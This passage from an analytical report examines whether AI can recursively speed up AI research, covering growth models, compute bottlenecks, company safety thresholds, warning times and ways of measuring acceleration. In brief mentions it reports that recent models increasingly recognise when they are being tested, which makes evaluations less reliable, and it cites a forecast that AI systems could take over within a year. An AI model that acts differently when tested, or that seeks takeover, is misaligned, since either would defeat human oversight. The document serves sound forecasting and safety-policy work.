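The loop can sustain itself only if AI improves in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster and faster, but the project still has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips across all of them and gains no additional labor. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

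Tadepalli's value of 1.07 for efficiency is barely above the required 1. To estimate capability, he uses METR's time horizon and assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do, which gives a value of 3.45, well above 1. However, length is a crude measure of how hard a research task is for AI. A short decision about what to study next may be harder to automate than a long programming job.

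Tadepalli then drew all his inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His firmer finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws. Researchers also know least about efficiency, since estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten.

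Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and supply of computing power stopped growing. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities around it, and the loop sustains itself if this product exceeds 1.

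Their loop has three links. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, for which they have fairly good data. The third is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They know least about this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. They measure capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and find that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

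The actual productivity gain per point appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9% per point.

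The true gap may be smaller. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the authors expect the effect to be growing. The 15% requirement is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changed, the requirement would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement, and effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

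Two of the researchers, writing for METR that month, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they conclude that they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection to a software feedback loop is that research takes computing power as well as labor. Testing an idea about training usually means training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only about 10% for final training runs. If the supply of chips stayed the same, a vastly larger research workforce would have to share it. The AI systems doing the research would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments.

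How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a producer shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to salaries and a company responds by using 2% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of 0 means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

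The table shows how research output changes when labor grows but computing power does not. It uses a standard production function in which the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding labor cannot raise output past a certain ceiling. As research approaches that ceiling, each additional AI researcher contributes less. In the growth model, this means a shrinks, so r eventually falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a large enough workforce can make up for the shortage of chips.

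Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated two versions of the production function. Labor and computing power appeared to be substitutes in the version that counted a company's research computing power directly, but strong complements in the version that assumed experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

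An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company with a constant staff buys 20 times as much of it. The company has shifted toward the cheaper input, so the elasticity is above 1 (about 1.3). But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 20-fold, and a useful experiment has to grow with them. Each experiment then needs 20 times the computing power at a tenth of the price, so its cost relative to a salary doubles. The company runs the same number of experiments per researcher even though they cost more, so the elasticity is 0. More data of the same kind would not show which answer is right, because that depends on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn something about the largest models.

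The history of AI gives some reason to think that the size of training runs matters. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose study is one of those behind Tadepalli's efficiency estimate, retrained older kinds of models with and without individual innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only a factor of about 2.6 came from improvements that help equally at every scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is much better than its predecessors in large training runs but only slightly better in small ones. If progress continued in this way, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could invent excellent methods but lack the computing power to benefit from them. Based on the scale-independent gains alone, Tadepalli's efficiency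 ratio would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

### Replies to the objection

Better software makes experiments more efficient, but it does the same for the largest training runs. If experiments have to keep up with those runs, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the company gains nothing from the more efficient experiments.

Their better reply is that experiments may not have to keep up. Researchers already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and a large automated workforce could look for more reliable ways to do so. It could also concentrate on methods that need less computing power, or on advances that need no experiments. Still, Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, and suggest that governments require companies to report more data to them and to outside auditors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams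 random amounts of labor and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Even with a ceiling, research could speed up temporarily. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output in the table still nearly doubles before it levels off. The ceiling could also rise if AI researchers became better than people at choosing experiments, since the company would learn more from each one. More capable models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, so a loop that stalls for lack of computing power could resume later. It would no longer run on software alone, and its speed would depend on how fast companies could make chips and build data centers.

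The computing-power objection therefore makes a long software-only explosion considerably less likely than the estimates of r suggest, but it does not rule one out. It also weakens Tadepalli's 49%, the most cautious-looking figure above, because his model leaves out experiments and so omits the obstacle that may matter most.

### Training time, easy gains and physical limits

Training time would also slow the loop, even if chips were plentiful. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a company cannot use the model for research until training finishes. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the "generation time" and argues that most models of the loop wrongly leave it out. Growth can approach infinity only if the generation time shrinks toward zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

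A minimum generation time would still allow very rapid progress. If software became twice as good with each round of the loop, four rounds a year would make it 16 times better, and twelve would make it about 4,000 times better. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up from the pace of human research to a much faster but steady pace, stay there for a while, and then level off.

Companies could shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Ord notes that AI can redesign the software tools around a model within seconds, but he expects the gains from these changes to run out if the model itself stays the same. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would help outsiders judge how much warning to expect.

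AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Further gains have to come from the other process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the low ones. The robot may fill a basket quickly and then be of no more use until someone builds a taller one. An early burst of discoveries is therefore weak evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

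Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers, as it often can in AI research, but in biology they may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, than for AI's abilities in general.

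Finally, every loop must end, because even perfect software could do only so much with a given chip. The best possible neural network might also fall far short of the best possible AI. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, because of missing training data or weaknesses in the AI that started it. Nobody knows how far away these limits are. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speedup requires software to improve by a factor of about 370, so only a fairly close limit would prevent it.

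### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits or the rest of industry. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

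These numbers are weak evidence about the profession as a whole, and the reasons participants gave are more informative. The team invited 182 people, many of whom had written about self-improving AI or were recommended by other participants. Those who agreed to talk may have taken the subject more seriously than those who did not. A single author developed the categories for analyzing the interviews.

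Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had often seen earlier objections proved wrong. Several academics described a culture that rewards criticism and makes talk of an intelligence explosion professionally risky. Skeptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate. The interviews cannot show which group judged the technical evidence better.

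Sixteen participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, which they often expected to be harder to automate. Some thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought it could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad, which even experienced people find difficult.

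AI's research judgment seems to have improved somewhat since the interviews. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. This suggests that AI can acquire judgment, although choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing a direction for a whole field.

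The participants also disagreed about whether fixed red lines, which resemble the companies' thresholds, would be useful. One participant, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the explosion people worry about. Skeptics of red lines often preferred rules requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

### People and organizations as the limit

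Some people expect the pace of human institutions to matter more than any factor in the growth model. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that self-improvement was a gradual change already happening, and that people wrongly imagine it as something that "one day somebody will try". A professor from China said the country's AI companies focus on applications and making money, and have little interest in an explosion.

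Cunningham and colleagues distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it. A company might have AI that matches its researchers at the same cost and still employ them, because organizations change slowly or because regulation requires it. Governments and local communities can also obstruct automation. Opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress continues to depend on more computing power, such opposition would slow it, but it would do less to stop a loop that runs on chips a company already has.

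The gradualist view is more convincing about AI's effects on the world than about the loop. Hospitals, courts and factories have to change how they work before AI can transform them, and new drugs and materials still need physical tests. An AI company faces few such delays in using a new model for its own research, and has a strong commercial reason to do so. The professor from China also told Field and colleagues that once AI can carry out whole research projects, people will become the bottleneck and companies will try to remove them. If the gradualists are right about the rest of society, society would be slow to benefit from a fast loop inside an AI company, and probably slow to respond to it.

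## How far along would the acceleration be when each threshold is met?

The companies' thresholds range from an AI assistant for every researcher to progress at five times its old pace. A fast feedback loop could take a company from one threshold to the next within months. The time between them depends on how much research speeds up as AI takes over the work.

### From automated work to faster research

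In the simplest model, AI makes a fraction f of the work instant and leaves the rest as slow as before. Research then takes 1 − f of the old time, so it is 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A project that used to take ten months takes five if AI does half of it, two if AI does 80%, and one if AI does 90%. Research is then two, five, and ten times as fast, respectively.

Going from no automation to 50% doubles research speed, and so does going from 80% to 90%. Thresholds set at high speeds are therefore met close together in time. The table shows two invented cases. In the first, the automated share rises by 2.5 percentage points every month. In the second, it starts at that rate but rises faster as research speeds up, because better AI arrives sooner.

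| Speed of research | Share of work automated | Month reached, steady rise | Month reached, accelerating rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 20 | 15 |
| 5 times | 80% | 32 | 19.2 |
| 10 times | 90% | 36 | 19.8 |

If the rise accelerates, the company takes about four months to go from twofold to fivefold speed, then only about 18 days to reach tenfold.

The thresholds would be further apart if the last tasks were much harder to automate than the first. Suppose AI halves the work left to people every year. The speed then doubles every year, so it reaches fivefold 16 months after twofold, and tenfold a year after that.

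Anthropic's condition about replacing its entire research staff corresponds to 100% automation, which comes after every speed in the table. In May, METR (2026) criticized the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

Google DeepMind's automation level is harder to place because it refers to the work of "any" team at Google that focuses on improving AI. If one team is enough, and that team does a tenth of the work, research would be only 11% faster when a model reached the level. If "any" means every team, a model would reach the level at roughly the same point as it would meet Anthropic's condition.

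### How much uplift a doubling takes

The simplest model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a rough conversion that includes it:

research speedup = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this formula to Anthropic in July 2026. If computing power stays the same, doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa thinks AI would have to automate more than 90% of coding to provide that much. His central estimate of Anthropic's uplift at the time, based on its code output, was about 2.5. In April, Greenblatt had written in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that an uplift of four would radically shorten his forecasts. Doubling the speed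 of research is therefore a later and more serious stage than it may sound.

Kwa then considers growth in computing power as well. If computing power grew eightfold over two years, it would multiply the speed of research by 8^0.45, or about 2.5. Research would then be about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution had doubled its speed, so a threshold that counted only AI's contribution would be met very late in the acceleration.

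Eightfold computing power and an uplift of 3.5 would multiply research effort by about five, but progress would probably speed up by less. Computing power already triples every year, according to Kwa, which by the same formula should make research 1.6 times as fast each year. Much of that gain only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy counts the total rate of progress, so extra chips can contribute to the doubling as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part. If AI supplied a factor of 1.7 and other causes supplied 1.2, the total would be just over two, which would meet the condition. Progress could reach five times its old pace before meeting the condition only if Anthropic raised its baseline. If Anthropic expected more chips alone to make progress 2.5 times as fast, doubling that baseline would put the threshold at five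 times the old pace, as in Kwa's calculation.

In the earlier example from Anthropic's policy, the pace of software progress has to triple because the total also includes gains from larger training runs. By Greenblatt's conversion, tripling that pace takes an uplift of about 7.4 instead of 3.5.

Ajeya Cotra reaches a similar range with a simpler formula in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. She assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the uplift has to be the square of the software speedup. She estimates that software progress would have to be two to three times as fast, which requires an uplift of four to nine.

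| Threshold | Pace of progress | Uplift required if computing power adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher | About 1.5 times | About 2 |
| Anthropic: doubled progress | 2 times | 3.5 to 9 |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold progress for several months | 5 times | 19 or more |
| Anthropic: all research staff replaced | Not specified | People no longer needed |

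The first row assumes that an assistant doubles what each researcher gets done, which is generous. Google DeepMind's acceleration level does not appear because its wording, "substantially" above historical rates, could describe any of these speeds.

### Does OpenAI's fivefold threshold let three years pass?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, from May 2026, argues that about three years of progress would occur before OpenAI's lagging indicator was met. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes progress stays at exactly five times the 2024 pace.

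Six months at five times the 2024 pace would amount to two and a half years of progress. Progress would also take time to reach that pace. If it climbed steadily from the 2024 pace over two months, it would average three times the 2024 pace and add another six months of progress. The total would then be exactly three years, and a slower climb would add more.

| Meaning of "several months" | Progress during those months, at the 2024 pace | Model generations, at four weeks each | Total progress if the climb took a year |
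|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | About 3 | 51 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | About 4 | 56 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | About 6 | 66 months |
| 9 months | 45 months | About 10 | 81 months |

Even under the strictest reading, more than a year of progress occurs if the pace suddenly jumps fivefold. If the pace takes a year to climb to that level, more than four years of progress occur under every reading. According to the critique, progress would also keep accelerating after reaching five times the old pace. If the pace rose steadily from five to ten times the old pace over the six months, those months alone would contain 45 months of progress.

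The criticism is therefore sound, and three years is a low estimate if the acceleration builds up gradually. But a gradual buildup would give OpenAI other signs to act on. Its High level comes much earlier, and the company has said it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI could also read "sustainably" as a forecast and declare the threshold met after one or two very fast generations, though the wording doesn't require it to.

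The critique dismisses OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman AI research scientist, because by the time it was met, AI would already do research better than the best human researchers. That indicator might still be met before the lagging one, depending on how much experiments slow research.

In the simplest model, research is five times as fast when AI does 80% of the work, so the fivefold pace could begin while people still do the other 20%. But if computing power is a constraint, Greenblatt's conversion implies that a fivefold speedup requires an uplift of about 19, meaning that researchers get 19 times as much done. AI would have to make about 95% of their work instant to achieve that. By then AI would be close to replacing them, and a superhuman AI researcher might well appear before the fivefold pace began. Even if the fivefold pace came first, such a researcher could appear during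 the months that OpenAI requires the pace to last.

The leading indicator has a good chance of coming first, but perhaps only by months. Both come well after a doubling of progress.

### The case that a doubling gives enough warning

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the text of a talk that predates the current thresholds, recommends that AI companies track the pace of software progress to detect early signs that AI is accelerating it. If acceleration builds slowly, a company that acts when the pace doubles will have time to prepare for what follows.

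The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the acceleration to build up slowly. He argues that even when AI can do every task that people can specify, people will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize but essential, so there would be no sudden change. In terms of the simplest model, the share of work left to people would never approach zero.

Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and users have not clearly benefited. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this slowdown worse if scientists all use similar models and their ideas converge.

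Some evidence suggests that a company can cross a twofold threshold before its models become very dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". The threshold may therefore come early enough to be useful, but the review does not show how long after it serious danger would begin.

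A limit on the speed of progress would also help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace. If the limit were four times the old pace, progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but never OpenAI's lagging indicator. The acceleration could still be dangerous, but it would not cut the time to respond to almost nothing.

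### The case that acceleration compounds

The opposing argument is that a doubling will quickly lead to much faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra starts from this estimate, and she thinks Anthropic has already met its threshold.

She estimates that doubling the pace of progress took an uplift of four to nine, but thinks the uplift may now be about ten. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. She compares an uplift of ten to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten people would not achieve the same, because they would have to divide the work and coordinate.

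If better models keep raising the uplift, each improvement takes less time than the one before. Cotra's naive extrapolation of this compounding reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

That result assumes that METR's estimate is about right and that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. It also assumes that labor keeps substituting for experiments as it does in Cotra's formula, which has no ceiling. If labor and computing power are strong complements, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, extra uplift soon stops helping. Finally, AI's gains have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The adjustment that raises Cotra's estimate of today's uplift to ten is also a reason for caution about the future, because part of every later gain will only offset that difficulty.

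Cotra calls the tenfold uplift very uncertain and says substantially higher or lower values are plausible. Her starting point is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

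Expectations also changed quickly, which is a further reason to take compounding seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, was also surprised. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's findings that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a speedup of that size by November less than a 4% chance. Anthropic's policy allows the company to declare a doubling that it only expects, but this would have given it little extra time if its forecasts had been like these.

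Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to OpenAI's leading indicator, though they use several methods that give different dates:

- their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026: a median of February 2027
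- a straight-line projection of AI's research judgment: July or September 2027
- a projection of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates: late 2027
- an exponential projection of the uplift that staff report: mid-2028

The interval between the present speedup and an AI that could replace the researchers is thus about three months by one method and 20 by another. The February date also moves later if the model must match a much smaller speedup in May. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and calls for a pause.

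Davidson breaks the loop into links and finds that the evidence for each has strengthened by a different amount. Better AI seems to add much more research labor than he had thought. He has changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labor can make up for limited computing power, and a little more about how much progress each unit of research effort produces. He concludes that the loop could "still go either way". The disagreement about probability is smaller than the difference in tone suggests. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%.

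### Two paths from the same estimates

A simple calculation shows how much the warning time depends on this dispute. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for AI's contribution in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the speedup grew by a factor of about 1.4 in six months. If that rate holds, it will grow by the same factor every six months.

The compounding path follows the growth model described earlier. A year's worth of progress at the old pace takes ten months at a speedup of 1.2 and about seven at 1.7. If that time keeps falling by three months every half year, it will reach zero in early 2028. The acceleration would have to stop before then, but the path may continue for a while.

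| Speedup from AI | Months after November 2026, steady path | Months after November 2026, compounding path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 times | 18.6 | 9.5 |
| 10 times | 30.5 | 12.0 |

The paths barely differ when the speedup reaches two. A company that met a twofold threshold could not tell from the speedup alone whether it had about 16 months or about seven before progress reached five times its old pace. On the compounding path, a response that took a year would finish after progress had passed ten times its old pace. These paths are illustrations, not forecasts, because many other curves fit two uncertain points.

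METR puts the total speedup at about two, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Anthropic's choice to count total progress therefore brings the threshold forward by only two or three months on either path.

### How much time would an earlier line buy?

The critique of OpenAI proposes a halt when models reach a time horizon of two months, because a good researcher might need about that long, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS would accept. In May, it estimated that this would leave roughly two years to prepare if the horizon doubled every 3.5 months.

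The two-year estimate depends on whether two months means calendar time or working time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts the time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026. Two calendar months contain about 1,460 hours, and models would take about two years to get there from 12. But METR measures time horizons in human working time, and two months of full-time work is only about 350 hours. At the same rate, models would reach that in 17 months.

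METR's latest figures, from November 2026, are a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. To reach 350 hours, the horizon has to grow 13-fold, or double 3.7 times. At that rate, this would take about 13 months, until around December 2027.

The doubling time could shorten or lengthen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a common argument that it will shorten: once AI has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks, the same skills should work over several months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would cross the line in 11 to 12 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's earlier data, instead predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of spending on computing power. If the doubling time returned to its earlier seven months,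 models would cross the line in about 26 months.

These figures give the time a company has to prepare before models cross each threshold. Warning time starts when they cross it. Nobody knows exactly when safeguards would come too late, so the next table uses the start of the fivefold pace as a stand-in for that point. It applies the two paths above to each threshold, on the assumption that time horizons grow faster as research speeds up.

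| Line | Warning time, steady path | Warning time, compounding path |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level, at about 1.5 times the old pace | 21 months | 12 months |
| A doubling due to AI alone | 16 months | 7 months |
| A two-month time horizon | 9 months | 1 month |

The two-month line would give more warning than OpenAI's fivefold threshold but less than a twofold one, and almost none on the compounding path. To match the twofold threshold's warning, the line would have to be set at little more than one working week. Models are already close to that, so the company would have little time to prepare before the line took effect.

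An outside evaluator can test a time-horizon threshold without knowing how fast the company's research is moving. A company could therefore adopt a horizon of a week or two alongside a doubling, as a check on its own judgment. But this would make it more likely to stop for an acceleration that never comes, because a model can do long, well-defined tasks and still be poor at the rest of research.

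Another kind of threshold would depend on how a company arranges its AI systems. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Narayanan thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is a better target for regulation than a threshold for computing power or superintelligence.

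A threshold set only at the closed loop does not correspond to a fixed amount of acceleration. If it forbade a closed loop until safeguards were in place, the company would have to build them before switching the loop on, and could take as long as it needed. But the threshold would not be met by an acceleration in which people stayed involved at every stage. Anthropic's estimated doubling happened while it still employed human researchers, so this threshold would probably be met after the doubling.

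## Can a company tell how much AI is speeding up its research?

A company can act on a threshold such as a doubling in the speed of progress only if it knows how fast its research is moving and how much of the change is due to AI. It can't measure either directly, but it can test its models on research tasks, ask its staff how much AI helps them, count the code they produce, or track how quickly its models improve. All of these methods have errors that are large compared with the differences the company needs to detect. Greenblatt estimates that AI has to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive before research goes twice as fast, and estimates of the productivity multiplier at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 range from about two to four.

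### Tests of research tasks

Tests of research skills are leading indicators, but models keep saturating them, which means scoring so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. CORE-Bench, for example, asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

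METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, because METR can add longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR times professionals with about five years' experience on the tasks, and each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

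By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite contained few tasks of that length, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on them. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes about 13 months, so the test could place this model only to within about a year of progress.

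METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to obtain the 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time given earlier. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the paper's full title. To place a model at the two-month line discussed earlier, METR would have to either go back to guessing or pay someone to work on a single task for two months.

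Another source of error is that the tasks are tidier than real research. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the result. In March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. METR's *Notes* warn that someone who takes the scores at face value may overestimate how useful AI agents are.

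OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well its agents do the company's own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore probably below three hours, a small fraction of METR's 27 hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

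*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and finds that time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. At METR's doubling time, horizons would take about 18 months to grow 33-fold, so a company that applied a time-horizon threshold to its own work would declare it met much later than one that used METR's tasks. Naam also reports that the gap is widening. A constant gap would matter less, because both measures would still show the same acceleration. OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement, but they give less support for the fastest extrapolations.

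### Choosing what to try

Most of these tests involve carrying out work that someone else has specified. In one such test from Anthropic, which does not saturate easily, a model has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training runs.

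A model's ability to decide which research is worth doing is harder to test, because success is hard to define and can take a long time to confirm. Designing an evaluation, like setting a research direction, involves deciding what is worth finding out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

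Anthropic's figure of 64% for research decisions, mentioned earlier, comes from a test on 129 moments that Anthropic picked because a researcher had gone off course. Models saw the work up to that point, and another copy of Claude judged whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. Researchers were bound to do badly in such a sample. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test doesn't show that Claude's judgment is better than a researcher's, though it does show improvement from one model to the next, since Opus 4.5 had scored 51% on the first set five months before.

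All such tests also become less reliable when models recognize that they are being tested, which METR found recent models increasingly able to do.

### Asking the staff

A company can find out more directly whether AI helps by asking the people who use it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare how much they produced with Mythos Preview to how much they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

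A 2025 METR trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. METR had open-source developers work on real programming issues and randomly chose which issues they could use AI on. Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of them had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff.

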